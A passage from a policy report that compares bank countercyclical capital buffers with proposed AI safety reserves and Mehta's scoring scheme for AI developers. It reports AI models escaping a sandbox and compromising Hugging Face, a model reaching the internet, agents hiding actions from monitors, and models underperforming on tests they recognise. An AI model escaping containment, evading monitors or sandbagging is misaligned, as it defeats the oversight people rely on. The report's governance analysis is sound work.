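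In practice, the most damaging fault was that a boom distorts the trend after it. Ten years of rapid borrowing raised the British trend from 110% of GDP in early 1999 to 150% in mid-2009. Once lending slowed, the ratio fell below this raised trend, and the gap turned negative and stayed negative. *Rethinking Macroprudential Capital Buffers*, an IMF paper by Miettinen and Nier (2025), shows the same pattern in other countries, including the United States and New Zealand. Miettinen and Nier say that many countries left the buffer at zero for years partly because officials felt unable to act while the gap was deeply negative. The rules allowed officials to act, but to ask banks for more capital they had to argue against the one indicator that every country published.

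*Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026), the Basel Committee's current guidelines, still uses the gap as the common reference and still warns that it does not work well everywhere or all the time.

### The buffers that existed in March 2020

Some 85 jurisdictions had adopted rules for a CCyB by the time the pandemic began. According to Miettinen and Nier, only 17 had a positive rate in force or announced:

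| Jurisdiction | Rate in force or announced | Rate after the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 2.5% | 0% |
| Norway | 2.5% | 1% |
| Denmark, Iceland, Nepal, Switzerland, United Kingdom | 2% | 0% |
| Hong Kong, Slovakia | 2% | 1% |
| Czech Republic | 2% | 0.5% |
| Bulgaria | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Ireland, Lithuania | 1% | 0% |
| Belgium, France | 0.5% | 0% |
| Luxembourg | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Germany | 0.25% | 0% |

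Some of these rates had been announced but were not yet in force. British banks, for instance, were meeting a 1% rate and had until December 2020 to reach 2%. The Swiss buffer applied only to home loans.

In Europe as a whole, the CCyB was small when the pandemic began. A joint report by the European Central Bank (ECB) and the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), *Using the countercyclical capital buffer to build resilience early in the cycle* (2025), puts the average CCyB across the EU at 0.3% of risk-weighted assets at the end of 2019, out of 4% for all buffers combined. Euro-area authorities gave banks €140 billion of capital relief at the start of the pandemic, of which only €12 billion came from the CCyB. Most of the rest came from loosening requirements that were not designed to be loosened.

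The United States had a framework too, but the Federal Reserve had never raised the rate above zero, so it had nothing to release. The United States also did not join the countries that later adopted a positive rate for normal times. It is missing from the Basel Committee's late-2024 list of those countries, and the 2026 guidelines permit such a rate but do not require it. The world's largest financial centre therefore provides no evidence on how releases work.

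### What the releases did for lending

The evidence comes mainly from Hong Kong, Britain and the EU, and most of it compares banks with one another. If a release helps, it should help most at banks that were close to their requirements, because those banks had the most reason to cut lending.

Miettinen and Nier review several studies that find this, including Wong and colleagues (2022) in Hong Kong and Couaillier, Reghezza and colleagues (2022) in the euro area. In Britain, Mathur, Naylor and Rajan (2023) found that banks that gained more from the buffer cut were more likely to keep making riskier home loans. The government's other pandemic relief did not cover new mortgages, which makes it easier to attribute this lending to the buffer cut. Dursun-de Neef, Schandlbauer and Wittig (2023) looked at EU countries and found larger effects where state loan guarantees were less generous.

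The size of the effect is less certain. In Lang and Menno's (2023) model, releasing one percentage point of capital lets banks short of capital lend up to 10% more. The Florence School of Banking and Finance cites this result in its case for early buffers. The figure is plausible as an upper limit, because a bank with just enough capital for a 9% requirement can support 12.5% more risk-weighted assets if the requirement falls to 8%. Banks with capital to spare would barely increase their lending.

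Sceptics had expected releases to have no effect. Abad and Garcia Pascual (2022) argued that less profitable banks may not find it worthwhile to use spare capital to lend more in a crisis. Miettinen and Nier reply that banks often have reasons to lend. Withdrawing promised credit lines would embarrass them, a borrower refused a new loan may default on an existing one, and a customer turned away may never come back.

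The pandemic tested this disagreement only mildly, because official support kept banks' losses low and many countries stopped banks from paying dividends. Heavier losses might have made releases more useful, because more banks would have been constrained by their requirements, or less useful, because frightened managers would have kept whatever capital they had. The best evidence from a crisis with real losses comes from Slovenia, where a 2008 rule change cut banks' capital requirements by nearly a percentage point on average. Sivec and Volk (2022) found that firms whose banks had one percentage point more spare capital afterwards received 11% more credit. The same banks set aside more money for bad loans, so they were not simply hiding their losses. These results are encouraging, but they come from one small country.

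How long banks expect a release to last also matters. A bank that expects the requirement to return within months has little reason to use the freed capital, and Couaillier, Reghezza and colleagues found that releases worked better when authorities convinced banks that the releases would not soon be reversed. In March 2020 the Bank of England said that it expected to keep the rate at zero for at least a year and would then give the usual year's notice of any rise. Poland has since gone further, saying that it would in principle wait at least two years before rebuilding the buffer.

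### A positive rate in ordinary times

If releases help but most countries have no buffer to release, the obvious remedy is to build the buffer sooner. Britain did this first. In 2016 the Bank of England announced that it would aim for a CCyB of 1% even when risks were neither low nor high, which is called a positive neutral rate. It raised this rate to 2% in 2019. The authority can go higher when risks rise above normal and cut to zero when a shock comes.

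The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) counted at least 17 jurisdictions that had adopted a positive neutral rate or were adopting one. Their targets ranged from 0.5% in Greece to 2% in Britain, the Netherlands, Sweden and Poland, and eleven of the 17 chose 1%. Australia, Estonia and the Netherlands were in this group but not among the 17 jurisdictions that had a buffer in March 2020. Norway and Denmark had buffers then but were not counted in 2024, because they raise their buffers early without naming a target.

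Countries did this partly to have more capital that authorities could release. They also wanted protection against shocks unrelated to credit, such as a pandemic or a war. Many no longer trusted their ability to spot a boom in time. Starting from a buffer rate of 1% or 2% gives an authority more time to watch the evidence and banks more time to reach the peak rate.

A positive neutral rate also has a political advantage. Under the original design, an authority had to show that lending was excessive before it could require extra capital, despite opposition from banks and politicians who were enjoying the boom. Under the new design, it can build a buffer without first winning that argument. Miettinen and Nier add that an authority with a buffer to release is under less pressure in a crisis to bend accounting rules and let banks hide bad loans.

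Countries differ on whether the neutral rate raises the buffer's peak or only makes banks build the buffer earlier. Suppose an authority without a neutral rate would have set the buffer at 2.5% at the peak of a boom. With a neutral rate of 1%, it can still stop at 2.5%, or it can count the 1% as cover for other shocks and go to 3.5%. According to the ECB/ESRB report, most European countries do not expect a higher peak.

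### Choosing the neutral rate

An authority that gives up predicting when losses will come still has to estimate how large they might be. Most base their estimates on past losses, stress tests or both, and then apply judgement.

The Dutch central bank started with peak accumulated losses, its term for the largest net loss a bank ran up over any continuous period. If a bank loses £3, loses £4, earns £1, loses £5 and then earns £6 in successive quarters, its peak accumulated loss is £11, over the first four quarters. The £1 profit is included because it helped to cover the losses around it. For Dutch banks between 2007 and 2016, the figure was €12 billion. The central bank set the neutral rate at 2%, which Miettinen and Nier say corresponds to about half of those losses. It also wanted a buffer large enough for a release to make a difference and for a partial release to be possible.

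The Bank of England uses past losses, research and its stress tests to set the CCyB rate. It keeps the rate at about 2% when measures of debt and asset prices are around their long-run average. It has estimated that the CCyB would have had to be between 3.5% and 5% for British banks to absorb their losses after 2007 without severely restricting lending.

The original design would have fallen short of that estimate even with a perfect warning, acted on in time. On the eve of the crisis, the formula would have set Britain's buffer at the maximum of 2.5%, which is only 50% to 70% of the capital the Bank thinks necessary. Authorities may go above 2.5%, but other countries need not apply the excess to their own banks' lending in Britain, and by late 2024 no authority had set a higher rate.

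ECB economists have experimented with a more formal method, simulating the same shocks hitting the euro area when risk was low, middling and high, and comparing the damage to GDP. If the buffer is 2.5% when risk is high, the results imply about 1.3% when risk is middling. The calculation takes the 2.5% maximum as given, so it shows how to scale the buffer to risk but not whether the maximum is right.

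Miettinen and Nier estimated how much less damage banking crises do when no credit boom precedes them. They split crises in 67 countries by how fast credit had grown beforehand and estimated losses from the share of loans that went bad. In advanced economies, a buffer of about 3% of risk-weighted assets would have covered the average crisis that followed slow credit growth, and 7.5% the average crisis that followed fast growth. In emerging economies the figures were about 6% and 7%. They warn against taking these numbers at face value, since they depend on assumptions about how much lenders recover from bad loans. The pattern is more useful than the levels. In advanced economies a credit boom predicts a worse crisis, which supports raising the buffer above neutral when one appears. In emerging economies a boom is a much weaker predictor of severity, so they would do better with a larger buffer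 all the time. Fandl, De Nora and Topi (2025), in *A Building Block Approach for Introducing a Positive Neutral Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, judged that a positive neutral rate would be feasible in Albania and worth its cost.

### Costs and objections

The costs look small if banks have time to adjust. Basten (2020) found that an extra percentage point of CCyB raised Swiss mortgage rates by about 0.08 percentage points. A profitable bank can meet a new requirement by keeping more of its earnings, and a bank that already has spare capital may only need to relabel it. The costs are higher for smaller banks with little room above their requirements, and for the small firms that borrow from them. Bank shareholders also lose some dividends, which helps explain why the industry objects to a measure that costs the economy little.

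Most countries have added the neutral rate on top of existing requirements. Britain and the Netherlands took more care to keep the total unchanged. When the Bank of England doubled its neutral rate, it reduced other requirements to match, so banks needed about the same overall capacity to absorb losses, but regulators could release more of it. For the three largest Dutch banks, the new rate replaced a fixed buffer that the central bank had lowered in March 2020.

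European authorities that have not adopted a neutral rate mostly object that it would duplicate the systemic risk buffer, a separate requirement that EU countries already have for dangers the other buffers do not cover. Some think the systemic risk buffer is the better tool for shocks from outside the financial system, and Italy chose to use it. The Florence School's comment concedes that this buffer may fit the original division of labour better, but concludes that after 2020 having both might not be a bad idea. EU law also gives the credit gap such prominence that some authorities doubt they are allowed to raise the CCyB without a boom, and most would welcome a change in the text. Hong Kong amended its law in 2023 for this reason.

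The Basel Committee takes no position on whether the neutral rate is better than the alternatives. There is not yet enough experience to tell, because most countries built their neutral-rate buffers after the pandemic. An early case came in October 2024, when Hong Kong halved its rate to 0.5%, below its neutral level, to help banks support a weak economy. Miettinen and Nier would reserve such cuts for times when capital requirements are holding back lending, because a cut at any other time removes protection that takes years to rebuild.

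### What authorities must still notice

Under the 2010 design, officials had to recognise a dangerous boom two or three years before it ended. With a neutral rate, they have to recognise when banks are already profitable enough to build the buffer without cutting lending, and when a crisis has already begun, which is much easier than predicting one. In *The positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer*, Muñoz and Smets (2025) use a model of the economy to reach a similar rule for building the buffer. In their model, the best buffers grow as banks' expected interest margins rise. For countries with poor data, Miettinen and Nier suggest a buffer with only two settings, a fixed positive rate most of the time and zero in a crisis.

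Britain's 2% neutral rate only partly removes the buffer's dependence on prediction. If the Bank of England's estimate is right, a crisis like that of 2007 needs between 1.5 and 3 percentage points more. Banks will have that extra capital only if the authority sees the boom coming and persuades them to prepare. This still depends on warning signs such as the credit gap, which the Basel Committee could test against 24 past crises, whereas an AI version of the gap would have no past crises to test against.

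## Buffers for AI

AI developers have nothing that does the whole job of a bank's equity. Four kinds of reserve might do part of it:

| Reserve | What someone keeps back | What it could absorb |
|---|---|---|
| Safety margin | A gap between a model's measured ability and the level that calls for stronger safeguards | Errors in the tests, and progress between tests |
| Time | A lead over rivals, or slack in the schedule | Delay while people find and fix a problem |
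| Money | Capital or insurance | Claims from people the AI has harmed |
| Spare capacity | Backup systems at banks, hospitals and other organisations | The loss of the main systems |

Like a good standing buffer in banking, a good reserve would be in place before a crisis, work whatever the cause, be measurable by outsiders, and be usable without unacceptable consequences for its owner.

### Safety margins

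Developers' tests can understate a model's abilities, and a model can improve after a test. A developer can allow for this by adding stronger safeguards before the model's test score reaches the level that requires them.

Suppose a model able to score 60 out of 100 on a test of hacking skill needs stronger safeguards. In the past, testers who tried harder have raised a model's first score by up to 8 points, and further training has added up to 5 points before the next test. A developer that adds the safeguards at 45 has a 15-point margin, which covers both increases with 2 points to spare. But if a new technique adds 20 points to a model that scored 44, the model reaches 64 without the safeguards.

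The European Union has written such a margin into its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the wording. A developer that signs the Code defines tiers for each serious risk, based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the current model has not reached. It then judges whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case the model improves after the assessment, testers failed to draw out an ability, or people get round the safeguards or switch them off. If the risk is unacceptable, or the developer can foresee that it soon will be, the developer must add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead. Where necessary, it must withhold or recall the model.

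The Code doesn't fix the size of the margin, but the margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and take account of matters such as how accurate similar assessments have been. The Dutch central bank similarly used past losses to set its neutral rate, but it had about a decade of figures from the same banks. A developer's errors on last year's models may be a poor guide to its errors on a model that works differently.

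A safety margin is in place before the shock. If a model turns out to be more capable than its score suggested, the margin absorbs the error whether or not anyone notices, just as equity absorbs a loss. But it covers only dangers that somebody thought to test for. A margin on hacking skill gives no protection against a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, or against harm that arises only when thousands of organisations rely on the same model. The Code also pairs this buffer with a forecast, as it calls for developers to estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far.

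Outsiders have trouble measuring the margin. The Code makes developers explain their margins to the EU's AI Office, but each developer chooses its own tiers and tests, as if every bank had its own definition of capital. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed, as a starting point for shared standards, that developers be required to show they have adequate safeguards before a model crosses each agreed level of capability. OpenAI suggested defining the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites the news site TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains that come from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's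 published figures come from its internal code, and nobody outside the company can verify them.

A developer can also use up a margin very quickly. In OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, the top level for hacking ability is Critical, which means a model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI decided that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might be Critical, and it tightened its controls without waiting to be sure. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it had concluded that Astra was Critical. Acting early was sensible, but it gained OpenAI less than four weeks.

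Once a model has reached the top level, its developer can no longer keep a buffer below the next one. The Basel Committee planned for this with its surcharges on the most important banks, adding a new step whenever a bank reaches the highest one. OpenAI started rewriting its framework as its models approached the top, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Some developers may have no framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) covers eight developers and lists frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

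### Time

A developer whose nearest rival is three months behind can spend up to three months making a model safer without losing first place. Slack in a release schedule works the same way on a smaller scale. Unlike safety margins, extra time can go toward any kind of problem, whether a security hole, a misbehaving model or a danger nobody foresaw.

Developers spent time on safety on at least three occasions in 2026:

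| Developer | What it stopped or delayed | For how long | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release | Two weeks | Its models broke into Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that Astra might be Critical |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model gained limited access to the internet |
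| Anthropic | Pretraining of new advanced models | Six weeks | No incident, according to Anthropic |

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for good results.

The first pause followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, during testing and compromised parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems, then decided project by project what could resume. The company also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and the work caused "great cost and delays" to its research, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical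 capabilities* (2026).

Some of the new protection outlasted the pause. OpenAI extended its automatic monitoring of models that use tools. This monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity. The rule requires little foresight, because staff can pause the activity without knowing what the model is doing.

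In September a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI paused training again. This time it had teams of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, try to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

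The pause was productive, but it is hard to tell whether it was long enough. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, published findings from a pilot review they had carried out earlier in the year. The review found several other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

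Both of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents, so they were closer to a bank raising new capital after a loss than to a standing buffer. Pausing afterwards worked because the incidents were small enough to survive. Anthropic said in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. It later delayed pretraining by six weeks and, according to InfoCom, said the decision was independent of any security incident. Anthropic's statement is the only evidence for this, but if it is true, then of the three pauses, this one comes closest to setting time aside beforehand.

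A pause's value also depends on what people can get done during it. Eleven days is long enough to close known security holes, but probably too short to settle an open research question, such as how to tell whether a model is hiding its intentions.

A developer that uses its lead time to stop alone loses a month of that lead for every month it waits, but if all developers stop together, their relative positions don't change. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI made this argument in November, citing the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards that would let developers be careful without losing ground. The Basel Committee's limits on dividends solve a similar problem for banks.

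A regulator could not require every developer to have a lead, because a developer can lead only if others are behind. It would also struggle to measure a lead, since developers keep their unreleased models private. It could instead require a minimum wait between the end of training and release, which every developer could meet and an outsider could check.

### Money

Some writers would copy Basel III more directly and require AI developers to keep capital in proportion to the danger of their models. A developer with a powerful model that nobody could interpret would need more capital than a developer with a narrow, well-tested product. The money would be in place before any harm occurred, and it would be easier to measure than a safety margin or a lead. Owners with more to lose might also take fewer risks.

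Suppose a developer has £20 billion of capital. If its model helps criminals steal £5 billion and the courts hold it liable, it can compensate the victims and stay in business. If the model disables payment systems across a continent and causes £200 billion of damage, the victims can recover at most a tenth of their losses. The owners lose £20 billion, the same as they would have lost if the damage had been £20 billion. If the model helps someone start a pandemic, compensation can't restore the lives lost, however much capital the developer has.

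A bank's equity absorbs losses automatically because they fall on the bank. When an AI model harms a third party, the developer bears none of the loss until a court or regulator makes it pay, perhaps years later. Capital requirements could ensure that the developer had the money, but victims would still need a law entitling them to it.

The size of the requirement would also be a guess, because regulators would need something like a risk weight for each model and would have few past losses to base it on. Banks gamed their risk weights even though those were based on long records of which borrowers repaid.

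Insurance could cover larger sums by spreading losses among many developers and users. An insurer that pays for accidents also has a reason to inspect its customers and charge careless ones more. But to set prices, it must estimate how often accidents will happen and how bad they will be, which is the knowledge that is missing. Insurance works best when customers are unlikely to claim at the same time, whereas a single flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims in a day. The housing crash put AIG in this position in 2008. An insurer that wanted to avoid AIG's fate would cap its payouts or exclude catastrophes, leaving the harms that worry people most uncovered.

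Money is a reasonable buffer for ordinary harms, such as fraud or faulty advice. It does little for harms that are too large to pay for or impossible to undo.

### Spare capacity outside the laboratories

People who depend on AI, or who might be attacked with it, can keep reserves of their own. Bank supervisors took up this idea in 2026. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Reuters, in Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that in October British supervisors were encouraging the largest banks to examine "bare metal" recovery, in which a computer system entirely independent of the bank's main one can take over if an attacker compromises the main one. The European Central Bank had given banks until the end of October to produce plans against cyber threats that use AI, including better backup and recovery. Supervisors also asked euro-area banks to find out where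 they and their suppliers use AI, and to make sure they could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. Some banks still had significant gaps.

A separate recovery system is the closest of the four to equity because it works whatever disabled the main system, whether a criminal, a rogue AI agent or a botched software update. The bank has to foresee which services its customers can't do without and how long they can wait, but not what will go wrong. An outsider can check the system by watching the bank switch over to it, and using it in an emergency does the bank no harm.

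A backup system must not share the main system's flaws. In September, OpenAI's agents found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much popular web software uses. If a bank's main and backup systems both contained a flaw like that, one attack could take down both. Reserves of easily sold assets have the same weakness when they consist of other banks' bonds.

Cost is the main obstacle. Reuters' sources describe these systems as expensive to build and maintain, and the British authorities plan to work with the industry instead of imposing a new requirement. A bank that pays for a backup gets only part of the benefit, because the rest goes to customers and to other banks that would suffer if payments stopped. The same was true of holding capital before 2008, and persuasion alone did not get banks to hold enough.

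Other dangers would need other kinds of spare capacity. A backup computer can't make stolen data secret again, and a pandemic requires hospital beds and vaccine factories. The general approach still applies, because hospital beds are useful whether or not an AI model contributed to the outbreak.

### Mehta's three scores

Regulators can compare banks by their capital ratios, but they have no common measure for comparing AI developers' safety margins or slack. Pranav Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, written for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes three scores that would determine how tightly a developer must control each of its models. Nobody has tested the proposal, and Mehta expects a pilot to replace its placeholder weights and thresholds.

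The scheme covers models that developers use internally, which are often their most capable versions. Most regulation applies only when a developer releases a product. A government body would collect reports of dangerous abilities and security breaches and pass them to expert groups with prepared responses. It would also use the developers' scores. For the United States, Mehta suggests dividing this role between two existing agencies. Neither now has the power to require such reports, so the scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot.

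The first score, Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), estimates how much damage a model could do if it misbehaved:

*ECAR = C × A × R.*

C is the computing used to train the model, counted in individual arithmetic operations (FLOP). A is its autonomy, from 0 for a model that can take no actions to 1 for the most autonomous system in the industry. R is its reach, also from 0 to 1, relative to the most widely deployed model. ECAR has the same role as a bank's risk-weighted assets. A large model with no tools and few users adds little to ECAR, just as a large holding of government bonds adds little to risk-weighted assets.

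Because the formula multiplies its factors, a very capable model in a sealed test environment would score almost zero. Mehta deals with this by setting a small minimum for R above a certain level of capability and having the government body recalculate the score whenever a model's reach changes. The breach of Hugging Face suggests the minimum should not be very small, since the models involved were supposed to be in a sandbox.

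The second score, Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH), counts the time that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, which developers call red-teaming:

*CRTH = the sum, over all testers, of hours × independence × access.*

The independence weight is lower for a developer's own staff. The access weight is 1.0 for testers who can examine the model's internals, 0.7 for those who can retrain it, 0.4 for those who can only send it requests, but in large numbers, and 0.2 for those with ordinary access. A low CRTH means people know less about the model, so the scheme treats it more cautiously.

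The third score, the Alignment Robustness Score (ARS), runs from 0 to 1. It reflects how consistently a model behaves safely when testers try to trick it or give it long tasks in unfamiliar conditions. Mehta describes what should go into the score but gives no formula.

A high ECAR, a low CRTH or a low ARS leads to tighter controls. The developer may have to isolate the model from networks, remove some of its tools, stop expanding its use, or submit it to audits and independent testing.

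Mehta calls these controls buffers, but they differ from a bank's equity, which is a stock that a shock uses up. Isolation and audits make harm less likely or limit its spread, but they leave no reserve to draw down afterwards. The scheme has a good equivalent of risk-weighted assets but no equivalent of capital. Mehta does mention extra time and money for safety, which a developer could keep in reserve, but he doesn't work out how much a given score should require.

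### A worked example

Mehta illustrates the scheme with Model X, an invented model that a large developer uses as an internal research agent. The regulator starts with the three factors in ECAR:

| Factor | Best estimate | Range | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, computing | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | None | The developer disclosed it |
| A, autonomy | 0.70 | 0.55 to 0.85 | Many tools, lasting memory and long tasks, but no right to deploy code by itself |
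| R, reach | 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.25 | About 400 internal users, but it writes to a software pipeline that feeds live products |

The computing figure is 30 times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. The best estimates give

*ECAR = 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵.*

The strictest tier begins at 5 × 10²⁵, so on this figure Model X falls below it. But the scheme uses the upper end of each range:

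*ECAR = 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 = 6.4 × 10²⁵.*

This puts Model X in the strictest tier. The rule is meant to discourage secrecy, since a developer that discloses less gets wider ranges and therefore a higher score.

Next comes the testing:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own red team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
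| A national AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

Model X falls well short of the 1,000 weighted hours required in the strictest tier, although the developer's own team alone spent more than 1,000 hours on it before weighting. Its ARS is 0.62, below its tier's floor of 0.75, because it refuses harmful requests reliably in short tests but less reliably in long tasks.

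Model X is therefore in the top tier and meets neither floor. The developer must block the model from writing to anything outside an approved list and suspend its access to the software pipeline until an independent audit is complete. It must not give the model more users or tools. It must also arrange independent testing, which would raise the CRTH, before the regulator reconsiders the tier.

The example is internally consistent, but small changes to the numbers alter the result. Mehta attributes the strict tier to the developer's incomplete disclosure of the model's tools, which widens the range for autonomy. But if the developer disclosed everything and A were exactly 0.70, the upper estimate for reach would still give 5.25 × 10²⁵, which is in the strictest tier. If the regulator instead knew the reach exactly but remained unsure about autonomy, the score would be 3.8 × 10²⁵, which is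 below that tier. Uncertainty about reach therefore puts the model in the strictest tier, so in this case the penalty for secrecy would not reward the developer for the disclosure Mehta wants.

The testing result also depends on a placeholder weight for the developer's own team. If that weight were 0.65 instead of 0.3, the total would be 1,008 hours and Model X would pass. Even at 0.3, the team could reach the floor by working about 1,370 more hours, which 35 people could do in a week. Mehta wants a pilot to discount hours spent repeating earlier tests, and the score would mean little without that discount.

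Another problem comes from measuring autonomy against the industry's leader. If a rival builds a system twice as autonomous as the previous leader, Model X's autonomy range halves, its ECAR falls to about 3.2 × 10²⁵, and the model leaves the strictest tier without having changed. Mehta presents this re-anchoring as a strength because it keeps the scale up to date with the industry. It does help identify the models that stand out, but a regulator also needs to know whether a model is dangerous, and that doesn't depend on whether a rival's model is more dangerous.

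### The Capability Surge Index

Mehta would also tighten the controls across the industry when AI progress speeds up and relax them when it slows. The signal is a Capability Surge Index, based mainly on how fast the combined ECAR of the leading developers' top models has been growing. Two quicker inputs are whether models have crossed levels of dangerous ability that developers declared in advance, and how steeply scores are rising on standard tests of AI agents. Mehta wants the index to cover weeks or a few quarters, since AI changes much faster than credit.

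The index has the same role as the credit gap, and the authority would use it with the same guided discretion. Mehta concedes that the index can't show whether progress comes from a race between developers or from ideas spreading, and points out that the credit gap doesn't separate dangerous booms from healthy financial growth either. That comparison is fair, but Mehta proposes no thresholds for his index, and regulators have no past AI crises from which to derive them.

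The re-anchoring problem is more serious here. Suppose two developers each have a model with an autonomy score of 1, and over six months both double the length of the tasks their agents can complete alone, without using more computing. Both models are still at the frontier, so both still score 1 and the combined ECAR doesn't change. The index's main input would therefore miss a simultaneous surge across developers, which is what a macroprudential index is meant to detect. The tests of AI agents should detect it, so a workable index would probably have to rely mainly on them.

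Authorities release banks' countercyclical buffer in a crisis, but that is when controls on AI models would be most valuable, so Mehta would relax them in calm periods instead. But a lull in progress does not make existing models any safer. His better argument is that rules which visibly loosen when progress slows are more likely to survive a change of government than rules that only tighten.

### Gaming the scores

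Mehta regards gaming as the most important way the scheme could fail. Developers would have a direct incentive to improve their scores without reducing the danger, as banks did with risk weights. He proposes three safeguards, modelled on Basel III:

- Standard tables would tell any trained assessor how to score a model's autonomy and reach, and would serve as a floor, like the output floor in banking.
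- Each developer would publish its own ECAR beside the standard one, so that everyone could see the gap.
- Outside auditors could check how a developer had chosen its factors, with penalties for serious misreporting.

All three protect ECAR, the score most like a bank's risk-weighted assets. Mehta argues that the other two scores help as well, because a low CRTH tightens controls, so a developer can't escape them by testing less. This is true, but it also gives developers a reason to game CRTH and ARS, and neither has an equivalent of the output floor. A developer could raise its CRTH with cheap hours of testing, and its ARS by training the model on the standard set of tests, which would improve the score more than the model's behaviour. The EU's Code has a rule that would help. Developers agree not to train on independent evaluators' test runs without the evaluators' permission.

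Unlike a mortgage, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. Mehta cites evidence that some models can deliberately do worse on tests they recognise as tests. Such a model could also behave better in tests than in ordinary use, and would then earn a high ARS and lighter controls. Auditors can catch a bank that understates the risk of its mortgages, because the borrowers eventually default. Mehta's main worry about a single model is that it might behave well until supervision weakens, and ARS would be least reliable in that case.

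### Rules that encourage racing

Rules that take effect when a model reaches a milestone could lead developers to rush releases. Suppose a regulator announces that once a developer's model passes a test, the developer must wait three months before each new release. A developer whose model is close to passing then has a reason to release everything it can first. It could also hide its best results, or release a series of models that fall just short of passing.

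Mehta would base the requirements on trailing measures, averaged over the past few months, and raise them gradually. A developer then gains little by rushing over a line in one month, because the average barely moves. He would also involve developers in setting the thresholds and give auditors strong powers to uncover concealed results. But trailing measures respond slowly to a sudden jump in ability, so he adds triggers that tighten the controls at once when a model crosses a level declared in advance. Those triggers bring back the sharp line that the trailing measures were supposed to remove. A regulator therefore has to trade off reducing the incentive to race against responding quickly to jumps.

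Another problem with the surge index is that it gives each developer little reason to slow down, because its controls apply to the whole industry. If five equal developers are subject to it, the one that causes a surge bears only a fifth of the burden. However, because everyone's controls tighten together, no developer falls behind the others by complying, which makes the index easier to accept than a pause that one developer takes alone.

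Voluntary frameworks may do worse, because competition can weaken them. AiNews reported that under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, the company might adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to check carefully before doing so. Even so, its protection could have weakened when competition was most intense, which is the opposite of how a countercyclical buffer works. Mehta notes that Anthropic's 2026 policy rewrite replaced earlier commitments to pause with published roadmaps and risk reports. The common limits that OpenAI proposed in November would address this by applying to all developers, but according to InfoCom the proposal does not specify how they would be enforced or what role governments would play.

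## Bank stress tests

A stress test estimates what a severe scenario, such as a deep recession, would do to a bank or a whole banking system. Regulators have used stress tests to look for hidden weaknesses in good times, to restore confidence during a crisis, and to set each bank's capital requirement. The tests have a poor record as warnings, since nearly all those that authorities ran before 2008 found that banks were sound. They worked much better once the crisis had begun.

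Stress testing comes from engineering. Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2012), in *Stress-testing macro stress testing*, identify four elements in any stress test: the firms' exposures, a scenario, a model that turns the scenario into losses, and a measure of the result, usually capital. A test can mislead if any of the four is wrong.

### From a scenario to a buffer

Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026), the annual US test covers banking groups with at least $100 billion of assets, of which there were 32 in 2026. That year's scenario was a severe global recession in which unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 percentage points to a peak of 10%, house prices fall by about 30%, and commercial property loses 39% of its value (Federal Reserve, 2026). Banks with large trading businesses also face a sudden shock to market prices, and some must assume that their largest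 trading partner defaults.

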